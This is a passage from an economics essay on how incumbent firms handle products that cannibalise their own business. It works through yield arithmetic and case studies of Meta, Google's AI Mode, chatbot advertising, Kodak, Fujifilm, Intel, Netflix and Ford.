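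Finally, the incumbent's shareholders may be unable to buy into the entrant, which may be a private start-up, a state-owned company or a small division of a conglomerate. If they can invest only after the successor has plainly succeeded, the price will already include that success, so the investment won't compensate them for their loss on the incumbent. They may then be able to get a stake in the successor only through the incumbent's own spending. The firm could race to develop the successor or buy a minority share of the entrant early, which would cost less and would not require it to win the race.

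## When the successor should start to earn, and Google's AI search

A firm that has built the successor still has to decide when to monetise it, which means starting to charge users or advertisers for a product people already use. Charging early brings in cash and shows what buyers will pay, which helps the firm decide how much capacity to build, while waiting gives people time to form a habit. Delay costs an incumbent more than it costs an entrant, because the incumbent loses the revenue from existing customers who move to a successor that earns nothing.

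### How much use has to grow

A product's yield is its revenue per unit of use, such as revenue per thousand searches. Suppose the successor's yield is 60% of the old product's and it takes half of all use. Average yield is then ½ × 100% + ½ × 60% = 80% of its old level, so total use must grow by 25% for revenue to hold, because 1.25 × 0.80 = 1. In general, if *s* is the successor's share of all use and *y* is its yield as a fraction of the old one,

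required growth in use = 1 ÷ (1 − s × (1 − y)) − 1

| Successor's share of use | Yield 0% of old | Yield 30% | Yield 60% | Yield 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| 25% | 33% | 21% | 11% | 5% |
| 50% | 100% | 54% | 25% | 11% |
| 100% | Impossible | 233% | 67% | 25% |

A firm can leave the successor free while few people use it, because a low yield hardly matters at that scale. Once the successor accounts for half of all use, the same yield is a serious problem. The firm therefore needs to work out how to charge before the successor becomes popular, and the firm may not get much warning.

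This calculation agrees with the earlier rule for the break-even cannibalisation rate. Suppose people used the old product 100 times, and total use then grows to 125, split evenly between the old product and the successor. Each now has 62.5 uses, so the old product has lost 37.5, which is 60% of the successor's use. That equals the successor's relative yield, so revenue breaks even. If less than 60% of the successor's use comes from the old product, revenue rises.

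Revenue is again only a proxy for profit. If an old use brings in 1 and costs 0.20 to serve, while a new one brings in 0.60 and costs 0.30, the margins are 0.80 and 0.30. If use is split evenly between them, the average margin is 0.55, so total use must grow by about 45% to keep profit the same.

### Why an entrant can afford to wait longer

Suppose people will use the successor 100 times a year if the firm charges from the start, and 150 times a year if it keeps it free for two years. Once the firm charges, each use earns 0.60. At a discount rate of 10%, charging from the start is worth 60 ÷ 0.10 = 600 to an entrant. Waiting is worth 900 two years from now, or 744 today, so the entrant should wait.

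Suppose the firm is an incumbent, and 60% of the successor's use replaces use of an old product that earns 1 each time. If the firm charges at once, it earns 60 from the successor and loses 60 from the old product. If it waits, it loses 90 a year for two years and then breaks even, so waiting costs it 156. With the same product and customers, the incumbent should charge immediately.

The best date to start charging, like the decision to launch at all, depends on how much of the displaced use the incumbent would have lost anyway. If half of it would have gone to a rival, charging at once is worth 300 and waiting is worth 294. If all of it would have gone, the incumbent is in the same position as the entrant and should wait.

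In the 1980s and 1990s, the economist Paul Klemperer used switching costs, the trouble and expense of changing supplier, to explain why firms set low prices first and high ones later. Suppose a service costs 10 a year to provide, and a customer who leaves after the first year would bear a cost of 4. The firm can then charge 14 in the second year without losing the customer to a rival that charges 10. At 10% interest, that extra 4 is worth 3.64 today, so firms competing for new customers will cut the first year's price to as little as 6.36. Economists call this invest-then-harvest pricing. In this example the firm makes no profit overall, because competition for new customers pushes the first-year loss up to the value of the later profit.

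A firm that must charge everyone the same price has to choose between investing and harvesting. A firm with many existing customers loses more by cutting its price, so it tends to charge more than a small rival and gradually lose share to that rival. An incumbent with two products can harvest the old one while it invests in the new one.

When advertisers pay, users put up with distracting and annoying ads instead of paying money, so an ad-free period works like a discount. It is a good investment only if users would find it hard to leave. They may stay with a chatbot that remembers years of their conversations, but if they can switch in a minute, a firm that starts showing ads will lose them to one that doesn't.

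### Meta's move from the feed to Stories and Reels

Meta has faced this problem at least twice since 2016, and its executives described it on calls with investors. Its apps Facebook and Instagram earned most of their money from ads in the feed, a scrolling list of posts. In August 2016 Instagram added Stories, full-screen photos and videos that disappear after a day, which the rival app Snapchat had made popular. Facebook added Stories in 2017, and people took to the format faster than advertisers did.

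On the July 2018 earnings call, Facebook's finance chief, David Wehner, warned that revenue growth would slow by high single-digit percentages in each of the next two quarters. He cited the promotion of Stories, exchange rates and new privacy choices for users. The shares fell 19% the next day, a loss of about $120 billion in market value. Revenue growth slowed from 42% in the second quarter of 2018 to 26% in the first quarter of 2019, then steadied at 28% and 29% in the next two. The company did not say how much of the slowdown came from Stories, so it is unclear how large the shortfall was or when it ended.

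The second move is better documented. In August 2020 Instagram launched Reels, a feed of short videos, to compete with TikTok. In October 2022 Mark Zuckerberg said that promoting Reels was costing Meta more than $500 million a quarter, because it took people's time away from formats that earned more. He expected this to end in 12 to 18 months. In October 2023 Meta said that Reels no longer reduced its total advertising revenue. In the meantime, annualized revenue from Reels had risen from $3 billion to more than $10 billion.

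Reels still earned less per minute than the feed, because a video takes longer to watch than a photo and so leaves room for fewer ads. Meta closed the revenue gap by raising Reels' yield part of the way to the feed's and by getting people to spend more time on its apps. The sum above shows that a firm can close the gap this way.

The shortfall was also small. The $500 million was less than 2% of Meta's revenue of $27.7 billion in the third quarter of 2022. Apple's new limits on tracking iPhone users cost Meta far more that year, about $10 billion by its own estimate. And Meta could sell Reels ads to its existing advertisers through the same system, in a format similar to Stories. A firm whose successor needs a new kind of advertising should expect to take longer.

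### Google from the transformer to AI Mode

Google partly invented the successor to its own search engine. NPR's *Can Google win the AI race without killing its cash cow?* (2026) reports that in 2017 eight Google employees developed the transformer, the neural network design that made today's chatbots possible. Google also built a chatbot called Meena, which employees could use years before the public had anything like it, but the company did not release it. At the time, Google had close to 90% of the American search market.

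OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google reportedly declared a "code red". NPR suggests that Christensen's theory, in which a firm's attention to its best business blinds it to a successor, could explain Google's delay. The replacement effect is another possible explanation, and Google's executives gave a third. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told staff that the company risked its reputation if it gave wrong information and had to move more cautiously than a small start-up.

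Dean's explanation had some merit. In February 2023 Google's first advertisement for its chatbot, Bard, contained an error about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Still, his explanation is hard to separate from the other two, because having a valuable product gives a firm more reputation to lose.

Google's conduct resembles the strategy in Conner's model, in which a leader develops a successor and shelves it until a rival moves. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. The model assumes that the leader loses little by coming second, but Google did lose something, since people already associated chatbots with OpenAI's product. Google also lost Noam Shazeer, one of the eight inventors of the transformer, and Daniel De Freitas, who had led the work on Meena. They left in 2021 and founded a chatbot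 company, Character.AI. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the start-up's technology and brought both men back. Despite the delay, Google's chatbot still became widely used. Bard became Gemini, whose app had 1 billion users by October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

In search itself, Google began in May 2023 with a trial in which volunteers saw AI-written answers above the usual links. In May 2024 it gave these answers, now called AI Overviews, to everyone in the United States, and that October it began to put ads in them. In May 2025 it opened AI Mode, a conversational version of search, to all American users (Rijo, 2026, *Is AI Mode doomed?*). In the terms used earlier, Google ran a small trial and then ran both products.

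The same month, testimony in Google's antitrust case gave evidence of what would happen to search if Google did nothing. A federal judge had ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and was hearing arguments about remedies. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen in April 2025 for the first time, and blamed AI. Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% that day. Google replied that its total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices.

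If Cue was right, chatbots were already taking searches from Google before AI Mode was widely available. Those losses would lower the baseline and strengthen the case for launching AI Mode, and they would not count as cannibalisation. Cue was not a neutral witness, though. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be Safari's default search engine, and the judge was considering whether to ban such payments. Evidence that AI already threatened Google made a ban look less necessary.

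AI Overviews seemed to cost Google little revenue. On the October 2025 earnings call, according to a summary by VectorShift, Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said that they earned about as much as search had before. This is plausible because an AI Overview sits at the top of an ordinary results page, which can still carry ads, whereas AI Mode replaces the page. On the same call, Pichai (2025) described AI as an "expansionary moment" for search, and for a while revenue growth was consistent with that. Pichai's *Q4 earnings call*, *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) and *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) report that search revenue grew 17%, 19% and 17% year on year in those quarters, compared with 15% in the third quarter of 2025.

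### The third quarter of 2026

On 28 October 2026 Alphabet reported that search revenue had grown by 12%, the second quarter in a row of slower growth. Google gave lower earnings from AI Mode as one of the reasons, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*. Search revenue was $63.35 billion, below the $64.85 billion analysts had expected, according to 赵 in *谷歌的“大麻烦”*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The next day Alphabet's shares fell by 12.6%, which Rijo describes as their worst day since the company began trading in 2004.

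The table draws on Xinhua and 赵 for the latest quarter, with year-earlier figures from Alphabet's accounts.

| Billions of dollars | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 102.3 | 127.6 | +25% |
| Search revenue | 56.6 | 63.35 | +12% |
| Cloud revenue | 15.2 | 30.7 | +103% |
| Cloud operating income | 3.6 | 11.1 | +210% |
| Total operating income | 31.2 | 40.6 | +30% |
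| Gain or loss on shares it owns | +10.7 | −8.7 | – |
| Net income | 35.0 | 26.5 | −24% |
| Capital spending | 24.0 | 51.4 | +114% |
| Free cash flow | 24.5 | −9.1 | – |

The fall in net income is very weak evidence about search. Alphabet owns stakes in other companies, including SpaceX and Anthropic, and must count changes in their value as profit or loss. Huamani (2026), in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, puts the loss on these stakes at 55 cents a share. Without it, Alphabet would have earned $2.67 a share instead of $2.12. Removing the previous year's gain on the stakes lowers that year's figure from $2.87 to about $2.19, so earnings from the business itself rose by roughly a fifth. One quarter earlier, gains on the stakes had helped lift earnings to $9.11 a share, far above analysts' forecasts (Kataria, 2026, *Alphabet postQ*).

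The growth in operating income also needs adjusting, because a $3.5 billion European fine reduced the 2025 figure. Without the fine, the rise is about 17% instead of 30%. Operating income was about 6% below analysts' expectations, so the disappointment was not only about the stakes.

The slowdown in search came from slower growth in ad clicks. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Alphabet's quarterly filing that paid clicks rose by 8% and the average price per click by 4%. Together these account for the 12% growth in revenue (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12). Over the first nine months of the year, the price also rose by 4%, but clicks rose by 11%.

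At the same time, the number of searches grew at its fastest rate in five years, according to Pichai, who gave no figure. If the growth was 20%, for example, revenue per search fell by about 7%. If ordinary searches also earned as much as before and AI Mode searches earned 60% as much as ordinary ones, AI Mode's share of all searches would have risen by about 17 percentage points in a year. On these illustrative figures, a fairly modest shift towards AI Mode could produce the result Alphabet reported.

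Schindler also blamed exchange rates, and expected them to affect the next quarter too. He said advertising experiments in AI Mode had given encouraging results and that Google was adding ads to more AI searches. Rijo reports that the company extended AI Mode ads to ten more countries that week. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* that Google is introducing ads in the United States that can appear during a longer conversation.

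The $1.5 billion shortfall in search revenue can't by itself explain why Alphabet lost $482 billion of market value. Even if the shortfall recurred every quarter forever, and all of it would have been profit, the loss of $6 billion a year would have a present value of 6 ÷ 0.10 = $60 billion at a 10% discount rate, an eighth of the fall in market value. Investors must have changed their minds about something larger, such as future growth or the cost of AI. A small change in expected growth would be enough. At the same discount rate, a profit that grows by 5% a year is worth 20 times next year's amount. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4.3%, it is worth 17.5 times that amount, about 12% less.

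The cost of AI may have mattered as much as search. Free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row, and its twelve-month total fell from $73.6 billion to $19.7 billion. Rijo says Alphabet has promised to buy $924.4 billion of chips, servers, electricity and other things in the coming years, and Huamani reports that the company expects capital spending to rise significantly again in 2027. Purchase commitments limit an incumbent's options, because it can delay a data centre only before contracting for it.

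### Two readings of Google's case

The critical reading is that Google's success has trapped it. It invented the technology, left it to someone else to turn into a popular product, and now sells a replacement that earns less than the original. 赵 quotes the investor Gene Munster, who thinks the miss may revive fears that AI will slow search's growth, and the Bernstein analyst Mark Shmulik, who asks whether AI products and agents are affecting the searches that earn the most. Shmulik's point is more worrying because most searches carry few or no ads, and a small share, such as searches for insurance or a hotel, brings in much of the money. A chatbot or shopping agent that took only those searches would hurt Google badly even while its total number of searches kept rising.

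On the favourable reading, Google is doing what a threatened leader should do. It has offered its best customers a lower-earning product, which the incumbents in Christensen's cases failed to do, and its search revenue is still growing. Pichai compared AI Mode with the move to smartphones, when Google improved the product first and revenue followed. The comparison has some basis. From late 2011, the average price per click on Google's ads fell for several years as people moved to phones, but clicks rose fast enough to keep revenue growing.

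The smartphone comparison is weaker in one respect, because on a phone Google still showed a list of links with ads among them, and people still had to click. An AI answer often makes the click unnecessary, so Google has to invent a new kind of ad as well as fit old ones onto a smaller screen. Meta's experience with Reels is a limited guide for the same reason.

Alphabet's published figures don't show whether AI Mode has helped or hurt search, because that depends on what search would have earned without it. If search revenue would have kept growing at 15%, it would have reached $65.1 billion in the quarter, and AI Mode cost Google about $1.7 billion. If growth would have been only 5% because people left for ChatGPT, search would have earned $59.4 billion, and AI Mode gained Google almost $4 billion.

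The growth in searches doesn't settle the question either. Kanchwala, in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, reports Pichai's statement that AI Mode searches are about three times as long as ordinary ones, so people may be asking things they would never have typed into a search box. These extra searches would lower the average yield without costing Google anything. But if Google counts each follow-up question as a new search, part of the growth may be one old task split into several steps. The average yield would also fall in that case, and Google would have lost money on the task.

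Google can measure this, even if outsiders cannot. It could hide AI Mode from a random group of users and compare what they search for, how many ads they click and how many of them leave with the same figures for other users. On 30 October one user reported that the AI Mode button had disappeared from his search bar. Rijo found no other reports and no explanation from Google, and notes that the company has been moving the button around for more than a year. If it was a test, it may have been this kind, and the disappearance would not mean that Google was retreating from AI Mode. Such an experiment would still miss part of the answer, because a user who cannot see the button this month may not give up on Google until next year.

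The results of Google's cloud business, which rents out computers and AI models to other businesses, support the optimists. Cloud added $15.6 billion of revenue over the year, more than twice as much as search did, and its operating income tripled. An analysis of search alone would miss these gains, even though the same research and much of the same equipment serve both businesses. Cloud also gives Google a use for capacity that search does not need, which supports Pichai's argument that the risk of overinvesting is low. This evidence is weaker because some cloud customers are AI companies that depend on investors' money, and Alphabet is one of those investors. The cloud business's $567.7 billion backlog of signed contracts includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake.

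Both readings can be right about different years. From 2017 to 2022 Google had the technology and no serious rival, and it held the product back, as a secure leader with a large profit to protect would. Since 2023 it has behaved like a threatened leader. The evidence for the first period is stronger because we know what happened. The evidence for the second depends on whether Google can raise AI Mode's yield, which is harder than what Meta took about a year to do.

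### When chatbot makers began to sell ads

Chatbot makers have started to earn money from their products at very different times. OpenAI sold subscriptions from February 2023 but kept ads out, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he thought of ads as a last resort. In February 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI began testing ads in the United States with users of the free version and the cheapest subscription. By then ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users, most of whom paid nothing. This delay is close to invest-then-harvest pricing, although OpenAI's need for cash to pay for computers probably also influenced the date.

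Microsoft put ads into its Bing search engine's chatbot in 2023, within weeks of launching it. Its small share of the search market meant it had little search revenue to protect, but it did have advertisers and a system for selling to them. Perplexity, a start-up that answers questions with AI, introduced ads in November 2024 and had dropped them by early 2026 because it worried that users would trust its answers less. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its chatbot, Claude, would carry no ads. It earns most of its money from businesses, so free users matter less to it.

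Google began selling ads in AI Overviews within five months of their American launch and moved quickly to test them in AI Mode, but in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, said there were no plans for ads in the Gemini app. This split is sensible because AI Mode mostly replaces searches that used to earn money, so Google loses revenue every month it runs without ads. Keeping ads out of the Gemini app for a year costs much less, since the app competes with ChatGPT for people who might otherwise not be using a Google product.

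## Firms that harvested, firms that switched and firms that switched too early

Nobody knows yet how Google's choice will turn out, but in several older cases we can compare what the firm expected with what happened. The most famous is Kodak, which dominated amateur photography for a century, built the first portable digital camera in 1975 and filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

### Kodak and a successor with thin margins

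Shih (2016), in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*, rejects the popular story that Kodak's managers failed to see digital photography coming, or saw it and protected film. He ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, so he is defending his own record, but Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022), two management scholars with less at stake, largely agree with him. For *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal*, they searched the company's archives and interviewed 23 of its former executives and engineers. As early as 1978, Kodak forecast that digital technology would replace film in the 2000s. Digital cameras began to outsell film cameras in 2002.

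Film was an unusually good business. Kodak coated it with up to 24 layers of chemicals at high speed in the dark, and Shih says only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert had the skill and scale to compete seriously. Cameras were cheap because their owners would buy film for years. In 2000 Kodak's photography division made an operating profit of $1.4 billion on sales of $10.2 billion, according to PetaPixel's *Why Kodak Died and Fujifilm Thrived* (2018).

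Kodak's sales showed no sign of the coming collapse. Its *Form 10-K* (2001), the company's annual filing with the American securities regulator, lists sales of consumer photography products at $7.16 billion in 1998 and $7.41 billion in both 1999 and 2000. Film sales began to fall in 2001. A forecast based on past sales would have missed the collapse, but the 1978 forecast was nearly right.

Even a perfect forecast would have given Kodak little reason to abandon film early. Suppose Kodak had known in 1980 that its film profit would last 20 more years. At a discount rate of 10%, those 20 years of profit would have been worth 85% as much as the same annual profit lasting forever.

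The replacement effect also influenced Kodak's decisions. When its engineers asked in the late 1970s whether to continue with the digital camera, the head of their division replied, "Yes, and I hope you will fail." Kodak later sold hybrids such as the Photo CD, which put scanned film pictures on a disc. Vinokurova and Kapoor interpret these products partly as a way to postpone the transition in Kodak's most profitable markets until it knew how to make money in digital markets.

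But Kodak did spend heavily. Vinokurova and Kapoor (2025), in *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise*, put its research spending at $28.7 billion between 1966 and 2006, though this covers everything from film to drugs. They also quote a securities analyst's estimate that Kodak had operating losses of $200 million to $400 million a year in electronic photography. At $300 million a year and 10% interest, ten years of losses would add up to about $4.8 billion. The business would have had to be worth that much at the end of the ten years for Kodak to recover what it lost by entering early.

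Kodak struggled to make money from digital cameras. A good engineer could buy all the parts and put one together, and by the end of 1998 more than 70 firms were selling over 250 models. PetaPixel cites a Harvard case study that found Kodak was losing $60 on each digital camera it sold by 2001. Its digital business did not break even until 2003. Kodak had the largest share of the American market in 2004 and 2005, but a few years later smartphones made separate cameras unnecessary for most people.

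If Kodak had not sold digital cameras, the other 70 firms would have taken its film customers anyway. So, by the reasoning used earlier for Kellogg's cereals, Kodak should have ignored the lost film sales and asked only whether digital cameras would pay for themselves, which they barely did. Cannibalisation is hard to blame for the bankruptcy, because a Kodak with no film profit to protect would have faced the same thin margins.

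Kodak also tried the separate unit that Christensen recommends. Shih's division operated apart from the film business and gained a leading market share. Kodak merged it with the film divisions in 2003, after some film managers had fought for jobs in the new business or control over how it sold its products. The separation seems to have worked as intended, but it could not make cameras profitable.

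### Shrinking the old business

Film was also difficult to harvest. It spoils with age, so Kodak could not make several years' supply at once, and yearly sales of one type fell below the smallest batch the factory could make efficiently. Making smaller batches raised the cost of each roll, and dropping a type pushed photographers towards digital cameras.

Fixed costs can make profit fall much faster than sales. Suppose film will bring in 140 next year before fixed factory costs of 40, leaving a profit of 100. If sales then fall by 20% a year, profit falls to 72, 50, 32, 17 and 6 in the following years. In the seventh year the factory loses money, although sales are still 26% of their first-year level. If the firm closes the factory then, the business is worth 223 today at a discount rate of 10%. The formula for decaying profit would give 333 if the firm used the 20% decay rate of sales. A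 firm should therefore estimate the decay rate of its profit instead of using the rate for sales.

For a while, Kodak could spread these costs over the film it made for cinemas. When cinemas moved to digital projection, Kodak could not cut costs fast enough. It was also spending heavily to enter the inkjet printer market, and it ran out of cash. Vinokurova and Kapoor attribute the bankruptcy to the combined cost of building up the printer business and closing down the film business.

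### How Fujifilm's choices differed

Fujifilm faced the same collapse but survived as a large company. World demand for colour film peaked around 2000 and fell by more than 90% in ten years, or about 20% a year. The Economist reported in 2012 that film had provided about 60% of Fujifilm's profit in 2000 and almost none a decade later.

The usual explanation is that Fujifilm diversified, but Kodak did too. Fujifilm used its knowledge of chemistry and coating to make other products, including the thin films inside flat screens and a skin-care line, Astalift, that uses antioxidant technology from photographic film, as the research firm Forrester describes in *TIER*. Kodak introduced a plain-paper copier in 1975 and bought the drug company Sterling for $5.1 billion in 1988, hoping to find medicines among the 500,000 compounds it had developed for film. Copiers and drugs made up more than two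 fifths of Kodak's sales in 1991.

The two firms differed more in what they kept. Kodak's copier business barely broke even after decades of investment. Kodak had borrowed to buy Sterling, raising debt from 35% to over half of its financing, and its film business could not generate enough cash to develop drugs, chemicals and photography together. Between 1994 and 1996 it sold or spun off the other businesses to concentrate on photography, a few years before film collapsed. Fujifilm instead raised its stake in Fuji Xerox from 50% to 75% in 2001. It had owned the copier business jointly with Xerox since 1962. Within a few years of the increase, copiers and related services brought in roughly 40% of Fujifilm's revenue.

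Kodak sold the parts of Sterling for about $6.2 billion in total, more than it had paid, though probably not enough for an adequate return over six years. The purchase was therefore less disastrous than accounts of Kodak's decline often suggest. The chemicals business, Eastman Chemical, did better, and Forrester notes that its revenue later reached ten times Kodak's. Kodak gave Eastman Chemical's shares to its own shareholders, so those who kept them still owned a thriving business after Kodak failed.

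In the mid-1990s Kodak's chief executive also looked for a buyer for the whole firm, approaching Xerox, Intel, Hewlett-Packard and Procter & Gamble among others. A sale might have been the best choice for shareholders. Kodak's market value was above $26 billion in 1996. In February 2001, the shares held by outside investors were worth about $13.0 billion, although annual sales of consumer film and related products had not yet fallen.

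Fujifilm kept part of its film business. It continued to make instant film for its Instax cameras, whose owners want a print within minutes, and sold about 10 million of those cameras in the year to March 2019. These customers still buy a cheap camera and then keep buying film.

### Intel and a baseline near zero

Managers often cite Intel as a firm that had the courage to abandon the product that made it successful. Intel invented DRAM, a type of memory chip that holds the data a computer is working on, and "had historically viewed itself as 'the DRAM company'", according to the Stanford teaching case *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's* (Burgelman, 1991). It decided to leave the DRAM business in 1985 and became the dominant maker of microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs.

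But by then Intel had little DRAM business left to give up. Andy Grove, then Intel's president, recalled that about a dozen competitors had caught up by the end of the 1970s (quoted by Commoncog). In a 1994 study of the exit, Burgelman put Intel's share of the DRAM market at 83% in 1974 and about 1% in 1984. Rumelt reports in *Intel's Fall From Grace* that Intel earned one cent a share in 1985 and lost $173 million in 1986, and that microprocessors were already profitable and growing.

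If the example firm's old product earned nothing, switching would be worth 500 and harvesting would be worth zero, so the choice would be easy. Microprocessors also did not replace memory chips, since a computer needs both, so Intel was not cannibalising anything. Its experience gives little guidance to a firm whose old product still earns 100 a year.

Burgelman's 1994 study explains how Intel came to leave the memory business before its leaders had decided to. Intel allocated factory space to the chips that earned the highest margin per silicon wafer. As Japanese competition lowered the price of memory, factory managers gave more and more space to microprocessors. The preference for high margins that holds firms back in Christensen's account helped Intel switch, because its new product had the higher margin.

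Intel's research spending did not follow the same rule. By Burgelman's account, DRAM still received about a third of the research budget shortly before the exit, although it had hardly any sales. Intel therefore lost money by holding on too long, as Kodak did by starting too early. A firm can make both mistakes at once if one department adjusts and another doesn't.

### Netflix and its DVDs

Netflix built its business by posting DVDs to subscribers. In 2007 it added streaming at no extra charge. In July 2011 it began charging for the two separately, which raised the price of having both from $9.99 to $15.98 a month. In September it announced that DVDs would move to a new company, Qwikster, with its own website, so customers who used both services would have needed two accounts.

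Netflix lost 800,000 of its 24.6 million American subscribers in that quarter, or about 3%. Its shares fell from nearly $300 in July to below $80 by the end of November. In October it cancelled Qwikster but kept the separate prices.

Netflix's accounts for the last quarter of 2011 show that, before central costs such as technology and administration, it made $194 million of profit on $370 million of DVD revenue, but only $52 million on $476 million of American streaming revenue. That is about $15 of profit per DVD subscriber and about $2.40 per streaming subscriber, so Netflix needed more than six new streaming customers to replace the profit from one lost DVD customer.

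On those figures, streaming looks no better than Kodak's cameras, but its costs were different. A camera maker has to buy parts for every camera, whereas a streaming service pays for much of its film library once, however many people watch. If Netflix had added 10% more American streaming subscribers in that quarter without spending more, its streaming profit would have risen from $52 million to about $100 million. Netflix went on to spend much more on films and series, but profit before central costs still rose to about a third of American streaming revenue by 2015. An incumbent comparing margins should therefore look at what the successor would earn at full size, especially if most of the successor's costs are fixed.

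Netflix kept harvesting its DVD business for twelve years with almost no marketing. DVD revenue fell about 19% a year, from $1.14 billion in 2012 to $146 million in 2022, and it shipped its last discs in September 2023. Between 2012 and 2018 DVDs earned more than $2 billion before central costs, which helped pay for streaming while the company was losing money abroad. By the end of 2023 Netflix had 260 million subscribers.

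This combination of harvesting and investing worked partly because the firm could serve its old customers cheaply until they left. Completely separating the two businesses went badly because many customers used both. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that these dual users tend to dominate among the early adopters of a new technology in developed countries. A separate unit may speed up decisions, but customers who use both products should not have to deal with two companies.

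Netflix was also lucky in its rivals. In 2011 the television studios were still licensing programmes to it and earning well from cable, and most did not launch large streaming services of their own until 2019 or later. If they had done so in 2012, Netflix might have faced something like Kodak's 70 competitors.

### Ford and the cost of being early

Ford invested in a successor before enough customers wanted it. In December 2025 it said it expected about $19.5 billion in charges, mostly from its electric vehicle business, and that it would stop making the F-150 Lightning, the electric version of its pickup. Fortune's *Ford takes a $19.5 billion hit as EV demand drops* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that the business had lost $13 billion since 2023. The charges exceeded Ford's reported operating income for the previous three years, according to Denning's *Will Ford's Massive EV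 Charge Be Another Dead End?* (2025).

Ford had already spent most of that money. Just Auto reports that only about $5.5 billion of the charges would be new cash payments, mainly in 2026, such as the cost of ending contracts. The other $14 billion or so is a sunk cost, which Ford recorded because its factories, equipment and designs are worth less than it paid for them.

Ford's reasons were lower demand than expected, high costs and changed rules (WHMI, *Ford Reinvests in Trucks, Hybrids, Affordable EVs, Battery Storage*, 2025). A federal tax credit for buyers of electric cars ended in September 2025, and Ford's electric sales that November were 61% lower than a year earlier. Jim Farley, the chief executive, had warned that electric cars would fall from 10–12% of the American market to about 5%, according to Fortune. A factory built for 11% of the market would then run at less than half its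 capacity, and the fixed cost per car would more than double.

Transport Topics' *Ford to Suffer $19.5 Billion Hit Tied to EV Reduction* adds that Ford had built far too much battery capacity and had bet on large vehicles that were bound to lose more money. A heavy pickup needs a large battery, which is the most expensive part of an electric car. Ford may also have read too much into early interest. Nearly 200,000 people reserved a Lightning before it went on sale in 2022, but the deposit was only $100 and refundable, so reservations measured curiosity better than willingness to pay.

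Other carmakers made similar admissions. General Motors recorded $7.6 billion of charges for 2025 related to electric vehicles. In February 2026 Stellantis, which owns Jeep, Peugeot and Fiat, announced charges of about €22 billion, and its chief executive said they largely reflected the cost of overestimating how fast the transition would go. When several firms make the same mistake at once, the cause is more likely to be reliance on the same forecasts and government policies than bad management at each firm.

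Ford still makes electric vehicles. Its electric division lost $4.8 billion in 2025, while its ordinary cars earned $3.0 billion and its commercial vehicles $6.8 billion, according to Analytics Insight's *Ford Posts Biggest Loss Since Recession*. The electric loss equalled about half of what the two older businesses earned. AutoInformed reports that Ford forecast an electric loss of $4.0 billion to $4.5 billion for 2026 and hopes the division will make a profit by 2029. Ford plans cheaper electric models from 2027 and expects hybrids and electric vehicles together to make up about half of its worldwide sales by 2030, up from 17%.

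Ford's surplus battery capacity had some value, but not enough to avoid a write-down of its investment. The company is converting battery production to make storage units for the electricity grid and plans to spend about $1.5 billion on that business in 2026. Pichai and Zuckerberg likewise expect surplus computers to have a second use.

The judgement that Ford switched too early depends on treating the American market as the relevant one. In China, electric cars and plug-in hybrids already make up about half of new car sales, and Chinese firms have become large exporters. Ford's spending might look cautious in that market. It is also unclear how much of the loss was a cost of selling pickups. American emission standards used to penalise carmakers that sold many fuel-hungry vehicles and few clean ones, so each electric car Ford sold also protected some of its profit on petrol trucks. Ford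 told investors in February 2026 that it expected a more stable year because of "a reset in the emission standards". When the government relaxed the standards, electric cars lost that part of their value to Ford, regardless of demand.

Policy can change much faster than technology, and in either direction. If a successor product depends on a subsidy, a firm can reduce its risk by first building what is useful under any policy, such as a hybrid system or a small battery line, and postponing the large factory.

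### Declining industries that still pay

A firm does not always need to replace a declining product. *End-game Strategies for Declining Industries* (Harrigan and Porter, 1989, reprinted from the early 1980s) argues that some shrinking markets remain very profitable for the firms that stay. Kathryn Harrigan had studied products such as vacuum tubes, cigars and rayon. People who owned a television with vacuum tubes needed replacement tubes for years after transistors had taken over, and they would pay a high price because the alternative was a new television.

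Porter's 1980 book describes four ways to handle decline, according to Management And Accounting Web's summary. A firm can try to lead the shrinking market, defend a niche, harvest in a controlled way, or sell early, before others recognise the decline. Harrigan also recommends a holding pattern until a specific uncertainty, such as pending legislation, is resolved. This would have suited carmakers waiting to learn whether the tax credit would survive.

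Investing to lead a dying market can be profitable, as a numerical example shows. Suppose two equal firms share the film business described above. Next year each brings in 70 before fixed costs of 20, and sales fall by 20% a year. Each firm makes money for six years and is worth 112. If one buys the other and closes its factory, it brings in 140 with fixed costs of only 20, makes money for nine years and is worth 325. It could therefore pay up to 213 for a rival worth 112 on its own. The gain comes from closing a factory and does not depend on raising prices, though a competition authority might object to a merger that leaves one seller.

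Such markets are much less attractive if rivals refuse to leave. A firm with a specialised factory that nobody else wants will keep producing as long as the price covers its running costs, which hurts every firm that stays. Kodak had one large rival in film, Fujifilm, which had the same reason to keep its machines busy.

Retreating to a niche depends on differences between customers. Adner and Snow (2010), in *Old technology responses to new technology threats*, distinguish racing, which means improving the old technology to compete with the new one, from retreat, which means moving the old technology to the customers it suits best. Klein (2009), in *Niche Markets for Obsolete Technologies*, repeats two of their examples. Hospitals kept using one-way pagers because their weak signals interfere less with medical equipment, and many music enthusiasts prefer vinyl records to digital recordings.

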